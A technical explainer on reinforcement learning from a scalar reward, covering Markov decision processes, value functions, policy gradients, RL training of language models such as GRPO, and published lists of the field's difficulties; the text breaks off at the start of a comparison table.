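# Reinforcement learning from a scalar reward: why it is hard

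## How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by acting and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the result. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to improve the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues (2017), in *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to behaviourist psychology, which supplied the idea of learning by trial and error, and to optimal control, the engineering theory of steering a system as well as possible, which supplied the mathematics. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without the model that an engineer in optimal control has of how the system responds to each action, so it has to find out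 by acting.

### The loop of action and reward

Arulkumaran and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot that must find its way to a particular place inside a building. At each time step, the robot's program receives a camera image and picks an action, such as rolling forward or turning left. After the robot moves, the environment, meaning everything outside the program, supplies a new image and a reward. A learning algorithm uses the record of that step to adjust how the program picks its actions, and the loop repeats. An episode is one run, from a starting point until the robot arrives or runs out of time.

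Someone has to choose the reward. Arulkumaran and colleagues suggest an estimate of the robot's remaining distance to its destination. A reward of 1 when the robot arrives and 0 at every other step is simpler and easier to calculate with.

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, a rule for the rewards, and a discount factor (explained below). The state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. The probability of each possible next state, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$, not on earlier history. This is called the Markov property. A transition is one step of the process and consists of a state, the action taken in it, the reward that followed, and the next state.

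The agent may not observe the full state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze in which an image of a door could come from many places, each of which calls for a different action. The usual remedy is for the agent to treat a memory of past observations, or a running summary of them, as its state.

The agent can start with very little information. The textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem* describes a small game on a grid of 25 squares, with monsters, a repair station and a prize that may be in any of four corners or absent. The agent is either damaged or undamaged, so there are 25 × 2 × 5 = 250 states. At the start, the agent knows only the number of states and a list of four actions. It doesn't know that a given state means it is damaged, or that visiting the repair station is useful. At each step it learns which state it is in and what reward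 it got, and it has to work out the rest from these.

The agent picks actions according to its policy and learns by changing that policy. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Under one policy, for example, the robot might turn left at a certain junction half the time and right the other half.

### Return and discounting

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward, and not the next reward alone. Later rewards usually count for less. With $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return is

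$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Suppose the robot reaches its goal with its tenth action and the discount factor is 0.9. The first nine rewards are 0 and the tenth is 1, so the return from the start is $0.9^9 \approx 0.387$. The return is 1 just before the last action and 0.9 one action earlier. Each return can be computed from the next one using $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, and many learning methods use this relation.

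Writers differ by one in the exponent of the discount factor. The formula leaves the first reward undiscounted, which makes the robot's ten-step route worth $0.9^{9} \approx 0.387$. Murphy's worked example discounts once for every step, which would make the route worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$. Both conventions rank routes in the same order. By the formula, a twelve-step route is worth about 0.314, so discounting favours the shorter route even though the reward at the end is identical.

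Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no natural end, and puts more weight on the near future. A discount factor of 0.9 is also equivalent to a 0.1 chance that the game stops at each step, so the agent in effect looks about ten steps ahead. At 0.99, it looks about a hundred steps ahead. The choice matters a good deal when the goal is far away, because at 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives with the hundredth action contributes only about 0.00003 to the return at the start.

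### Value functions

Chance enters through the policy and often through the environment as well, so the same starting point can lead to different returns. A value function averages over them. The state-value function is

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s],$$

the return to expect, on average, from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on. The action-value function is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'),$$

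the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Here $r(s,a)$ is the average reward that follows the action at once, and the sum averages the values of the states it may lead to.

Suppose the robot is at a junction where turning left gets it to the goal with its third action, counting the turn, and turning right gets it there with its eighth. At a discount factor of 0.9, the action values are $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for left and $0.9^7 \approx 0.478$ for right. If the policy picks each direction half the time, the junction's state value is the average of the two, about 0.644. The advantage of an action is the difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which here is about +0.166 for left and −0.166 for right. If the policy changes so that the robot always turns left, the junction's value rises to 0.81 even though the building hasn't changed, because a state's value depends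 on the policy as well as the state.

### Learning from experience, on-policy and off-policy

The agent has to estimate these values from what happens to it. It can wait until an episode ends and average the returns that followed each action, which is the Monte Carlo approach. Or it can adjust an estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,Y - Q(s,a)\,].$$

Here $Y$, the target, is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the current estimate moves towards $Y$. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

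Two classic algorithms, SARSA (short for state-action-reward-state-action) and Q-learning, differ only in which estimate they put into the target. Suppose the robot turns left into a corridor and receives a reward of 0. Its current estimates in the corridor are 0.8 for going on and 0.2 for turning back. The robot still occasionally acts at random, and this time it turns back. SARSA uses the estimate for the action the robot took, so the target is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Q-learning uses the estimate for the best available action, so the target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the old estimate for turning left was 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, SARSA lowers it to 0.468 and Q-learning raises it to 0.522.

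SARSA is an on-policy method, which means it learns the value of the policy that produced the data, including that policy's random exploratory actions. Q-learning is off-policy and learns about the best policy it can infer while another policy chooses the actions, so it can also reuse transitions from an older version of the agent or from a different controller.

Another family of methods skips the step of choosing actions by their estimated values and adjusts the policy directly. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return, the direction of steepest improvement, in the undiscounted case, is

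$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\, Q^{\pi_\theta}(S_t, A_t)\Big].$$

A policy-gradient update makes each action the agent took more probable, in proportion to the return expected after it. This expected return, the action value, is unknown, so REINFORCE, the oldest such algorithm, uses the return the agent actually got in that episode. Most later versions subtract a baseline, often an estimate of the state value, so that actions with better-than-average results become more probable and other actions become less probable. The basic method is on-policy because it averages over episodes produced by the current policy.

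### Tables and networks

In the monster game, an agent can store its action values in a table with 250 × 4 = 1,000 entries. The robot cannot do this with camera images. Even for greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits, and the robot will almost never receive exactly the same image twice.

The solution is function approximation. A neural network takes the image as input and computes the value estimates, or the action probabilities, using the same adjustable weights for every image. An update made in one corridor therefore also changes the estimates for similar corridors the robot has never entered. This is called generalisation, and large problems can't be solved without it. But because the weights are shared, a change that improves the estimate for one state may worsen it for another, which doesn't happen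 in a table, where each entry can change separately.

### A language model as an agent

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on such models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and maps the terms of Markov decision processes onto text generation.

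| | Robot in a building | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Where the robot is and what surrounds it | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | A movement or a turn | The next token |
| Transition | Uncertain: wheels slip, people close doors | Certain: the token joins the text |
| Policy | The program that picks movements | The model's probabilities for the next token |
| Reward | 1 on arrival, otherwise 0 | A verdict on the finished answer, 0 before that |
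| Discount factor | Below 1, for example 0.9 | Usually 1 |
| Episode | One run through the building | One complete answer |

The model itself is the policy, so training needs no separate controller. At each step, the model chooses from a vocabulary that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Even with 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{45}$ possible ten-token strings.

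The reward can come from a second model trained on human preferences. For mathematics and programming, it often comes from an automatic checker, which compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. The checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes it as the standard way to train a model after its initial training on text.

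With such a checker, the expected undiscounted return equals the probability of success, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. The value of a prompt is therefore the model's pass rate on it. If the model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, the prompt's value is 0.3. Partway through an answer, the value is the chance of success from that point. If a token raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.5, its advantage is 0.2. The model isn't given these intermediate values, and Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that they are often hard to estimate.

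When a model works as an agent that uses tools, researchers often describe the process in larger units. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the state is the history of the interaction, and an action is a whole stretch of text, such as a code edit or a tool call. The next state depends on both what the model wrote and what the tool returns.

Language-model training is typically off-policy in practice, Han and Hu explain, although it looks on-policy because the model learns from its own answers. One piece of software generates the answers quickly and another computes the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Many systems also generate answers while training continues, so some answers come from an outdated version of the model.

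The common correction, importance sampling, weights each answer by its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. For a whole answer, this ratio is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If each of 1,000 tokens were 1 percent more probable under the policy being trained, the answer would receive a weight of about 21,000. Engineers therefore cap the ratios or correct token by token, which makes updates steadier but introduces some bias.

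### How supervised learning differs

Most machine learning outside reinforcement learning is supervised. A supervised version of the robot would learn from camera images that a person had labelled with the correct direction, such as "left" or "straight on". A language model goes through a supervised stage when it learns to reproduce written examples of good answers, where the correct next token is known at every position. In supervised learning, the dataset is fixed before training starts, and the learner's mistakes do not change it. The usual theory also assumes that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same unchanging distribution. The reinforcement-learning robot instead gets a score for the turn it took, without being told which turn was right. Each image it sees depends on the one before, and a change in its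 policy changes which rooms it visits and therefore the data it learns from.

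## Difficulties named in the reinforcement-learning literature

Since 1961, researchers have been publishing lists of what makes learning from reward difficult. The lists overlap only in part, and several mix difficulties that come from learning by reward with ones that any controller would face, such as worn motors or the risk of an accident.

### The published lists

In 1961 Marvin Minsky described what he called the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss after many decisions, and the result doesn't show which decisions caused it. He also remarked that a trainer who gives rewards must be able to recognise success but doesn't need to know how to achieve it.

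Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, name six central issues. Four are difficulties for the learner: trading off exploration (trying actions it knows little about) against exploitation (repeating actions that have brought reward), learning from delayed reward, generalising to new situations, and coping with hidden state. The other two are establishing the field's mathematical foundations and building a model of the environment to speed up learning. According to the survey, the most important difference from supervised learning is that the learner is not told which action would have been correct.

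They also point out that an agent's mistakes often count while it is still learning, whereas a supervised learner's errors during training usually don't. They therefore favour measuring regret, the reward an agent loses compared with behaving optimally from the start. If a perfect robot would earn 1 in every episode and the learning robot fails 200 times before it masters the route, its regret is 200.

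Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, single out two features of reinforcement learning, trial-and-error search and delayed reward. In her course notes, Riddle (1999) lists delayed reward, exploration, partially observable states and the need to learn several related tasks. She notes under exploration that the agent's actions influence the distribution of its training examples.

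In *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013) give a very different list of difficulties, which they call "curses": too many dimensions, costly real-world trials, inaccurate models of the robot, and the difficulty of expressing a goal as a reward. They also observe that reinforcement-learning data are usually neither independent nor identically distributed.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented a neural network that learned to play seven video games from screen images. It describes how reinforcement learning differs from the settings in which deep learning had succeeded until then. The reward is often sparse, noisy and delayed, sometimes by thousands of steps. Successive states are highly correlated, and the distribution of the data changes as the agent learns new behaviour. Correlation was probably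 added to the listed difficulties this late because it harms a neural network more than a table of values.

Arulkumaran and colleagues name three challenges. The agent must find the best policy by trial and error, with the reward as its only learning signal. Its observations depend on its actions and can be strongly correlated in time. The consequences of an action may also appear only many steps later. In their example, a robot may pass several junctions before reaching a dead end.

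Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, identified nine challenges that keep reinforcement learning out of working systems. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, kept the nine but reordered them, putting learning from limited samples first. They illustrated the challenges with robots, medical treatment and recommender systems, in which an agent may have to choose among millions of items.

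The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists four difficulties: the absence of a teacher, exploration, delayed or sparse feedback, and correlated data that depend partly on the agent's actions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems, names two practical challenges: there is often too little data for an agent to learn about each user from scratch, and conditions may change so much that engineers have to redesign the system.

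In the table, "list" marks a difficulty that is in a work's own list of difficulties, and "text" marks one discussed elsewhere in the same work. A dash means only that the difficulty is not in the list.

| Source | Score only, no correct answer | Delayed reward | Exploration | Correlated data | Data depend on actions | Partial observability | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1961 | text | list | text | – | – | – | – |
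| Kaelbling and colleagues, 1996 | text | list | list | – | – | list | Generalisation; learning a model |
| Sutton and Barto | list | list | list | – | – | – | – |
| Riddle, 1999 | list | list | list | – | list | list | Several related tasks |
| Kober and colleagues, 2013 | text | – | text | text | text | text | High dimension; costly trials; inaccurate models; stating the goal |
| Mnih and colleagues, 2013 | list | list | text | list | list | text | Noisy reward |
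| Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2017 | list | list | list | list | list | text | – |
| Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2019 and 2020 | – | list | text | – | text | list | High dimension; few samples; safety; stating the goal; real-time response; explanations; learning from fixed logs |
| *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026 | list | list | list | list | list | – | – |
| *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Scarce data; changes after deployment |

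Delayed reward appears in eight of the ten lists. High dimension and the difficulty of stating the goal appear only in the lists about robots and other real systems. Explanations, fixed logs and related tasks each appear once.

### Three causes

The recurring difficulties have three causes: the feedback is only a score, the data arrive in sequence, and the data depend on what the agent does. Simpler learning problems help separate these causes. Kober and colleagues arrange such problems along two axes, the complexity of the reward and the complexity of the interaction between the learner and its environment.

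The problem of choosing among gambling machines isolates the effect of a scalar reward. In the version Kaelbling and colleagues describe, each machine pays 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability, and the player has a fixed number of pulls. A pull reveals nothing about the other machines, so the player has to explore. If every machine displayed what it would have paid, the player would not need to explore. Credit assignment is trivial because each payment follows directly from the pull that earned it.

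To see the effect of sequence alone, suppose a person drives the robot through the building while a program learns to predict the correct turn from the camera images. The person labels every image, and the program's predictions do not affect the route. Consecutive images still look similar, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand images from random places.

In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task, so the learner gets correct answers. But once the learner takes control, its mistakes change what it sees next. Kober and colleagues note that errors can then compound, because a wrong turn may take the robot somewhere the demonstrations never covered. The fact that data depend on actions therefore makes learning harder even when the feedback is perfect.

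Credit assignment over time is a problem only when a learner makes a sequence of choices and receives a score rather than the correct answers. Kaelbling's passage on delayed reward describes the general reinforcement-learning problem as a network of gambling problems in which each choice also affects which problem comes next. An agent may collect insignificant rewards for a long time before it reaches a large one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that in most games only the final position has a reward, of −1, 0 or +1. A teacher who supplied the correct move at every turn would remove the credit-assignment problem, however long the game lasted.

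The same textbook argues that having no teacher is an advantage, because a supervised learner can learn no more than its examples provide, while a reinforcement learner has no such limit. This overstates the limit on supervised learners, which can generalise beyond individual examples. But it does explain why people accept the difficulties of learning from a score, since they can use this method where nobody knows the best action.

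### Entries with other causes

Some entries would remain if an engineer wrote the controller by hand. A robot arm must not hit anyone, a recommender system has to respond within milliseconds, and a doctor wants to know the reason for a proposed treatment. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues express safety limits as a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^k(\pi) \le V_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

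where $R(\pi)$ is the total reward under policy $\pi$, $C^k(\pi)$ is the accumulated cost of type $k$, such as overheating, and $V_k$ is the highest acceptable level of that cost. Learning makes the constraints harder to satisfy, since an exploring agent tries actions whose effects it does not know, and the records of a well-run system contain few accidents to learn from.

High-dimensional input makes both supervised and reinforcement learning harder. Kober and colleagues discuss a robot arm that keeps a ball bouncing on a racket. The state consists of the positions and velocities of seven joints and of the ball in three dimensions, which makes 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 numbers. If the designer divides each number into only ten levels, there are $10^{20}$ states. A supervised learner may only need to do well on the kind of data it has, but a reinforcement learner may have to visit distant parts of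 this space to find out whether it can do better there.

Running many trials on a physical robot is difficult because the hardware is slow and fragile. The robot can't run at a hundred times its normal speed, and someone may have to put the ball back after each failure. A simulator avoids these problems but introduces errors of its own. In the ball-bouncing task, simulations suggested that contact between ball and racket would be very hard to control. The task turned out to be easier on the real robot because the elastic string joining the ball to the racket kept pulling the ball back.

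Late rewards pose a different problem from slow motors and slow sensors, although Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list all three as one difficulty. If a motor responds three steps late, the delay is a property of the machine, and the designer can allow for it by including the last few actions in the state. If a treatment takes months to show its effect, the learner faces the credit assignment problem of working out which of many decisions helped.

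The data an agent receives can change for two reasons. The environment may change whether or not the agent is learning, as when a pump wears out. The agent may also change its own policy, which causes the shift in data that Mnih and colleagues describe and would stop if the policy stayed fixed. A badly specified reward comes from the people who choose it, but it does more damage when the agent has nothing else to learn from.

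These practical difficulties can make strong algorithms fail. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built eight of their nine challenges, all except explanations, into simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole and making a humanoid figure walk. They trained two leading algorithms of the time for 30,000 episodes per task. Both did well on the unmodified tasks, but when the researchers combined several challenges, performance collapsed quickly even at mild settings. The experiment does not show how often such combinations occur in real systems, and 30,000 attempts are more than many physical robots could make.

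### Partial observability

An environment is partially observable when the agent cannot observe its full state, as in the maze with look-alike doors. The standard model extends the Markov decision process with an observation function $O(x \mid s)$, which gives the probability of observing $x$ when the true state is $s$.

Suppose a building has an east corridor and a west corridor that look identical to the robot's camera. The goal is to the left at the end of the east corridor and to the right at the end of the west one. The robot starts in each corridor equally often, and gets a reward of 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one. If it uses only the current image, it must turn left with the same probability $p$ in both places, so its chance of success is

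$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5.$$

No value of $p$ does better, and more training doesn't help, because the average reward is 0.5 after either turn. The images lack the information needed to choose the correct turn, and changing the form of the feedback wouldn't fix that. A supervised learner would get the same picture labeled "left" half the time and "right" the other half.

Suppose the robot now passes a door on its way in, red before the east corridor and blue before the west one. If it remembers the colour, it can succeed every time by turning left after red and right after blue. The corridor image is the same as before, but together with the door image it identifies the state.

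Memory can also handle doubtful evidence. As Arulkumaran and colleagues explain, algorithms for such problems typically maintain a belief, a probability for each possible state, and update it from the last action and the new observation. If the camera reads the door's colour correctly nine times out of ten, the belief that the robot is in the east corridor after a "red" reading is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

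The corridor images are equally likely in both places, so they leave the belief at 0.9, and turning left succeeds nine times out of ten.

Neural-network agents usually take a more direct approach. A single screen of the game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames. A fixed window fails if the useful clue is older than that, for example if the robot passed the coloured door ten images ago. A recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step, can in principle keep the clue for longer. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite an experiment in which a recurrent agent played Atari games equally well with only one frame at a time.

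Riddle notes that the best policy may include actions chosen specifically to observe missing information, as when the robot goes back to look at the door. If no door or other landmark distinguishes the corridors, memory helps only after a wrong turn, by letting the robot remember which direction failed. A robot without memory that returns to the same spot after each mistake would never leave the west corridor if it always turned left, and would need two tries on average if it chose at random.

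Hidden information can also make an environment seem random or seem to change over time. A robot that cannot tell the corridors apart finds that a left turn seems to work at random. If the robot starts in the east corridor in nine episodes out of ten, it learns to turn left and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If those proportions later reverse, its success rate falls to 10 percent, and the building appears to have changed. This is why Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat partial observability, randomness and non-stationarity as one challenge.

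*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes how incomplete information further complicates credit assignment for language models that use tools. A coding agent may take 20 to 100 or more turns over one task, and it sees only the files and test results it has requested. If it makes an edit that is sensible given what it has read but fails because of a file it has not opened, the outcome reward is 0, just as it would be after a careless edit. According to the survey, most current methods assign credit by outcome, so they do not distinguish a poor decision from a reasonable one made with too little information.

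## What a reward tells the learner and what it leaves out

The gambling machines show that a score makes learning harder even when each reward follows directly from a single decision. Sutton and Barto explain why by separating two kinds of feedback. Evaluative feedback measures how good the chosen action was, so it depends entirely on that action. Instructive feedback gives the correct action, which is the same whatever the learner did. If the robot gets a reward of 0.6 for turning left, it can't tell whether turning right would have earned 0.2 or 0.9. If a person labels the camera image "turn right", the robot knows the correct action whichever way it turned.

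Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare the learner to someone walking around with a mobile phone in search of good reception. Each reading scores the current spot but doesn't show where the best spot is, or even which way to walk next. A spot is the best only relative to the others, so the person has to try weaker spots to find out that they are weaker, whereas someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop when the name turns up. A right-or-wrong reward is partly an exception, because if 1 is the highest possible reward and an answer reliably earns it, no other answer can do better. But a reward of 0 doesn't show which of the other answers is right.

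### Why the learner has no slope to follow

A supervised learner is given the correct answer and can calculate which way to adjust its estimate. Suppose a network estimates a temperature of 18 degrees and the correct value is 21. The loss is the squared error, (18 − 21)² = 9. Because the learner has this formula, it can calculate the slope of the loss with respect to its estimate, 2 × (18 − 21) = −6. The negative slope means that a higher estimate would reduce the loss. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure for neural networks, then calculates how each weight should change. If the learner received only a score of −9, it could at best narrow the correct value to 15 or 21.

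A reinforcement learner usually cannot calculate such a slope, because the reward comes from an environment it can't differentiate. The robot's reward depends on wheels, floors and doors for which it has no equations. The checker that scores a language model's code has no useful slope even when every line of it is known, because its output is flat except where it jumps from 0 to 1. The model also picks its tokens by a random draw, and a token cannot change by a small amount. The reward is therefore the agent's only feedback on how good an action was, so it has to learn by comparing the rewards of different actions.

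### The REINFORCE gradient

The agent can, however, differentiate its own policy. A single reward may jump between 0 and 1, but the average reward changes smoothly with the probabilities of the actions. Ronald Williams used this fact in 1992 for the REINFORCE algorithm, which Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive from one identity of calculus. For a single decision, the expected reward is

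$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a).$$

The reward $R(a)$ of an action doesn't depend on the policy's weights $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_a R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a).$$

This sum contains the reward of every action, and the agent has tried only one. The identity $\nabla \ln \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, rearranged as $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \ln \pi$, solves the problem by turning the sum into an average over the actions the policy takes:

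$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(A)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A)\big].$$

The agent can estimate an average from samples. It takes an action, receives the reward, and moves its weights in the direction $R(A)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A)$.

The same step works for a whole episode $\tau$, whose probability is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

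$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they vanish when the agent differentiates, leaving

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the episode. This is why the method needs no model of the environment. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the agent can leave those out of that action's multiplier without changing the average. Doing so gives the policy gradient with action values described earlier.

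In these formulas, the reward only multiplies the vector $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is exactly the update a supervised learner would make if $a$ were the correct label. Suppose there are ten equally likely actions, and the policy computes their probabilities from ten numbers, called logits, with a softmax. The update for sampling action 3 raises its logit by 0.9 units and lowers each of the others by 0.1. A reward of 1 leaves this update unchanged, 5 makes it five times as large, 0 cancels it and −1 reverses it. No reward for action 3 can single out action 7 as the better choice. Davis and Recht therefore describe most reinforcement learning on language models as supervised learning in which the model generates the training outputs itself.

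### Baselines and groups of answers

The agent can subtract any number $b$ from the reward, as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the action taken, without changing the expected gradient. The probabilities always sum to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A baseline matters because the agent has to estimate the average update from samples. If a designer adds 100 to every reward, the best policy stays the same, but plain REINFORCE now pushes up the probability of every action it samples, with a weight of 100 for a bad action and 101 for a good one. The effect of the added 100 cancels out over many samples, but in a small batch the update mostly reflects which actions happened to be sampled. Subtracting a baseline of about 100 removes the problem.

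For language models, the baseline often comes from a group of answers to the same prompt. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes $M$ answers, and answer $i$ gets the weight

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. Each right answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and every token in an answer receives that answer's weight. The mean includes the answer's own reward, which makes the expected update before the division 7/8 as large but leaves its direction unchanged.

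When all eight answers in the group are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing to the update. Davis and Recht conclude that no version of policy gradient can make progress on a task if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what the model learns to maximise. Davis and Recht show that, with right-or-wrong rewards, choosing how to weight the answers amounts to choosing an increasing function of the pass rate $p$ to maximise. Plain REINFORCE maximises $p$, and GRPO maximises approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Training only on the right answers, with equal total weight for each question, maximises approximately $\ln p$. These functions all have the same optimum for a single question, but they divide the learning effort differently when there are many. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer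 any of the alternatives to $p$.

### Guessing a label among K classes

A classification problem makes it possible to measure exactly what is lost when a score replaces the answer. Barto and Dietterich point out that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement-learning task by using the loss to define a reward, although this makes the task harder. (In general, the reverse conversion isn't possible.) Suppose an image belongs to one of $K$ classes, and the true class is $y$. The agent guesses a class and receives 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Only one term of the expected gradient survives:

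$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \mathbf{1}\{a = y\}\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a) = \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y).$$

The expected policy gradient is the pass rate times the supervised gradient. It therefore points in the same direction as the supervised gradient, and with ten classes and a uniform policy it is a tenth as large. Nine guesses in ten are wrong and, without a baseline, produce no update.

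With a baseline of 0.1, every guess produces an update, but the average update stays the same. A right guess has a weight of 0.9 and raises the correct logit by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A wrong guess has a weight of −0.1, which lowers the guessed class's logit and raises each of the other nine, including the correct one, by 0.01. The average increase in the correct logit is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, compared with 0.9 in supervised learning.

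The agent can recover the full supervised update by guessing until it is right and then using the correct guess as the label. Davis and Recht mention this as a valid but impractical way to do supervised learning. If each guess is right with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ guesses on average, which is ten for the uniform policy and a thousand at a pass rate of 0.001.

The trick works this well only because one answer is right and luck plays no part. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the example of two gambling machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. A player who starts by choosing each equally often, and then imitates the choices that led to a payout, will choose the better machine 50.5 percent of the time. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1 percent of the possible gain, because a payout is nearly uninformative about which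 machine is better. Russo proves that, at a single decision, the relative gain from imitating successes equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. This is 0.0001 for the two machines and 9 for the ten-class problem, where a success is nearly as good as a label and the pass rate goes from 0.1 to 1 in one step.

### Many images at once

When a network learns many images together, the pass-rate factor also affects how the update is divided among them. The factor shrinks the update most for hard images. At a pass rate $p$ of 0.01, the average push on the correct logit, $p(1-p)$, is about 0.01, whereas supervised learning would give 0.99. The push is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and falls back to about 0.01 at 0.99, because the supervised gradient shrinks as the network improves. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) says that a classifier devotes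 more of its update to an image it gets right 99 percent of the time than to one it gets right half the time, which is true of the pass-rate factor but not of the average push.

Osband's remedy is to multiply each update by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the advantage and the surprisal, $-\ln \pi(a)$, which is large for improbable actions:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{advantage} \times \text{surprisal}}}.$$

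Suppose the policy makes a guess that it gave a probability of 0.01. If the guess is right and has an advantage of 0.5, the gate is about 0.91. If it is wrong and has an advantage of −0.5, the gate is about 0.09. The gate therefore keeps most of the effect of a rare success but little of the effect of a rare failure. The rationale for discounting rare failures is that the policy already avoids those actions.

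The average reward is a common baseline, but it doesn't always make updates steadier, because rare failures can be a large source of noise. Suppose a policy gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other nine. With no baseline, the variance of a single update, summed over the ten logits, is about 0.001. With the average reward of 0.9 as the baseline, the variance is about 0.136, because one guess in ten now causes a large push against a class the policy rarely picks.

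The method in *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) multiplies each sampled answer's probability by the exponential of its standardised reward, rescales the results to sum to 1, and trains the policy towards this distribution as if it were a label. Kaddour also derives the factor by which each method multiplies the supervised gradient in the one-right-answer problem. The table gives these factors for ten classes, using exact averages.

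| Method | Pass rate 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Factor at 0.99 ÷ factor at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
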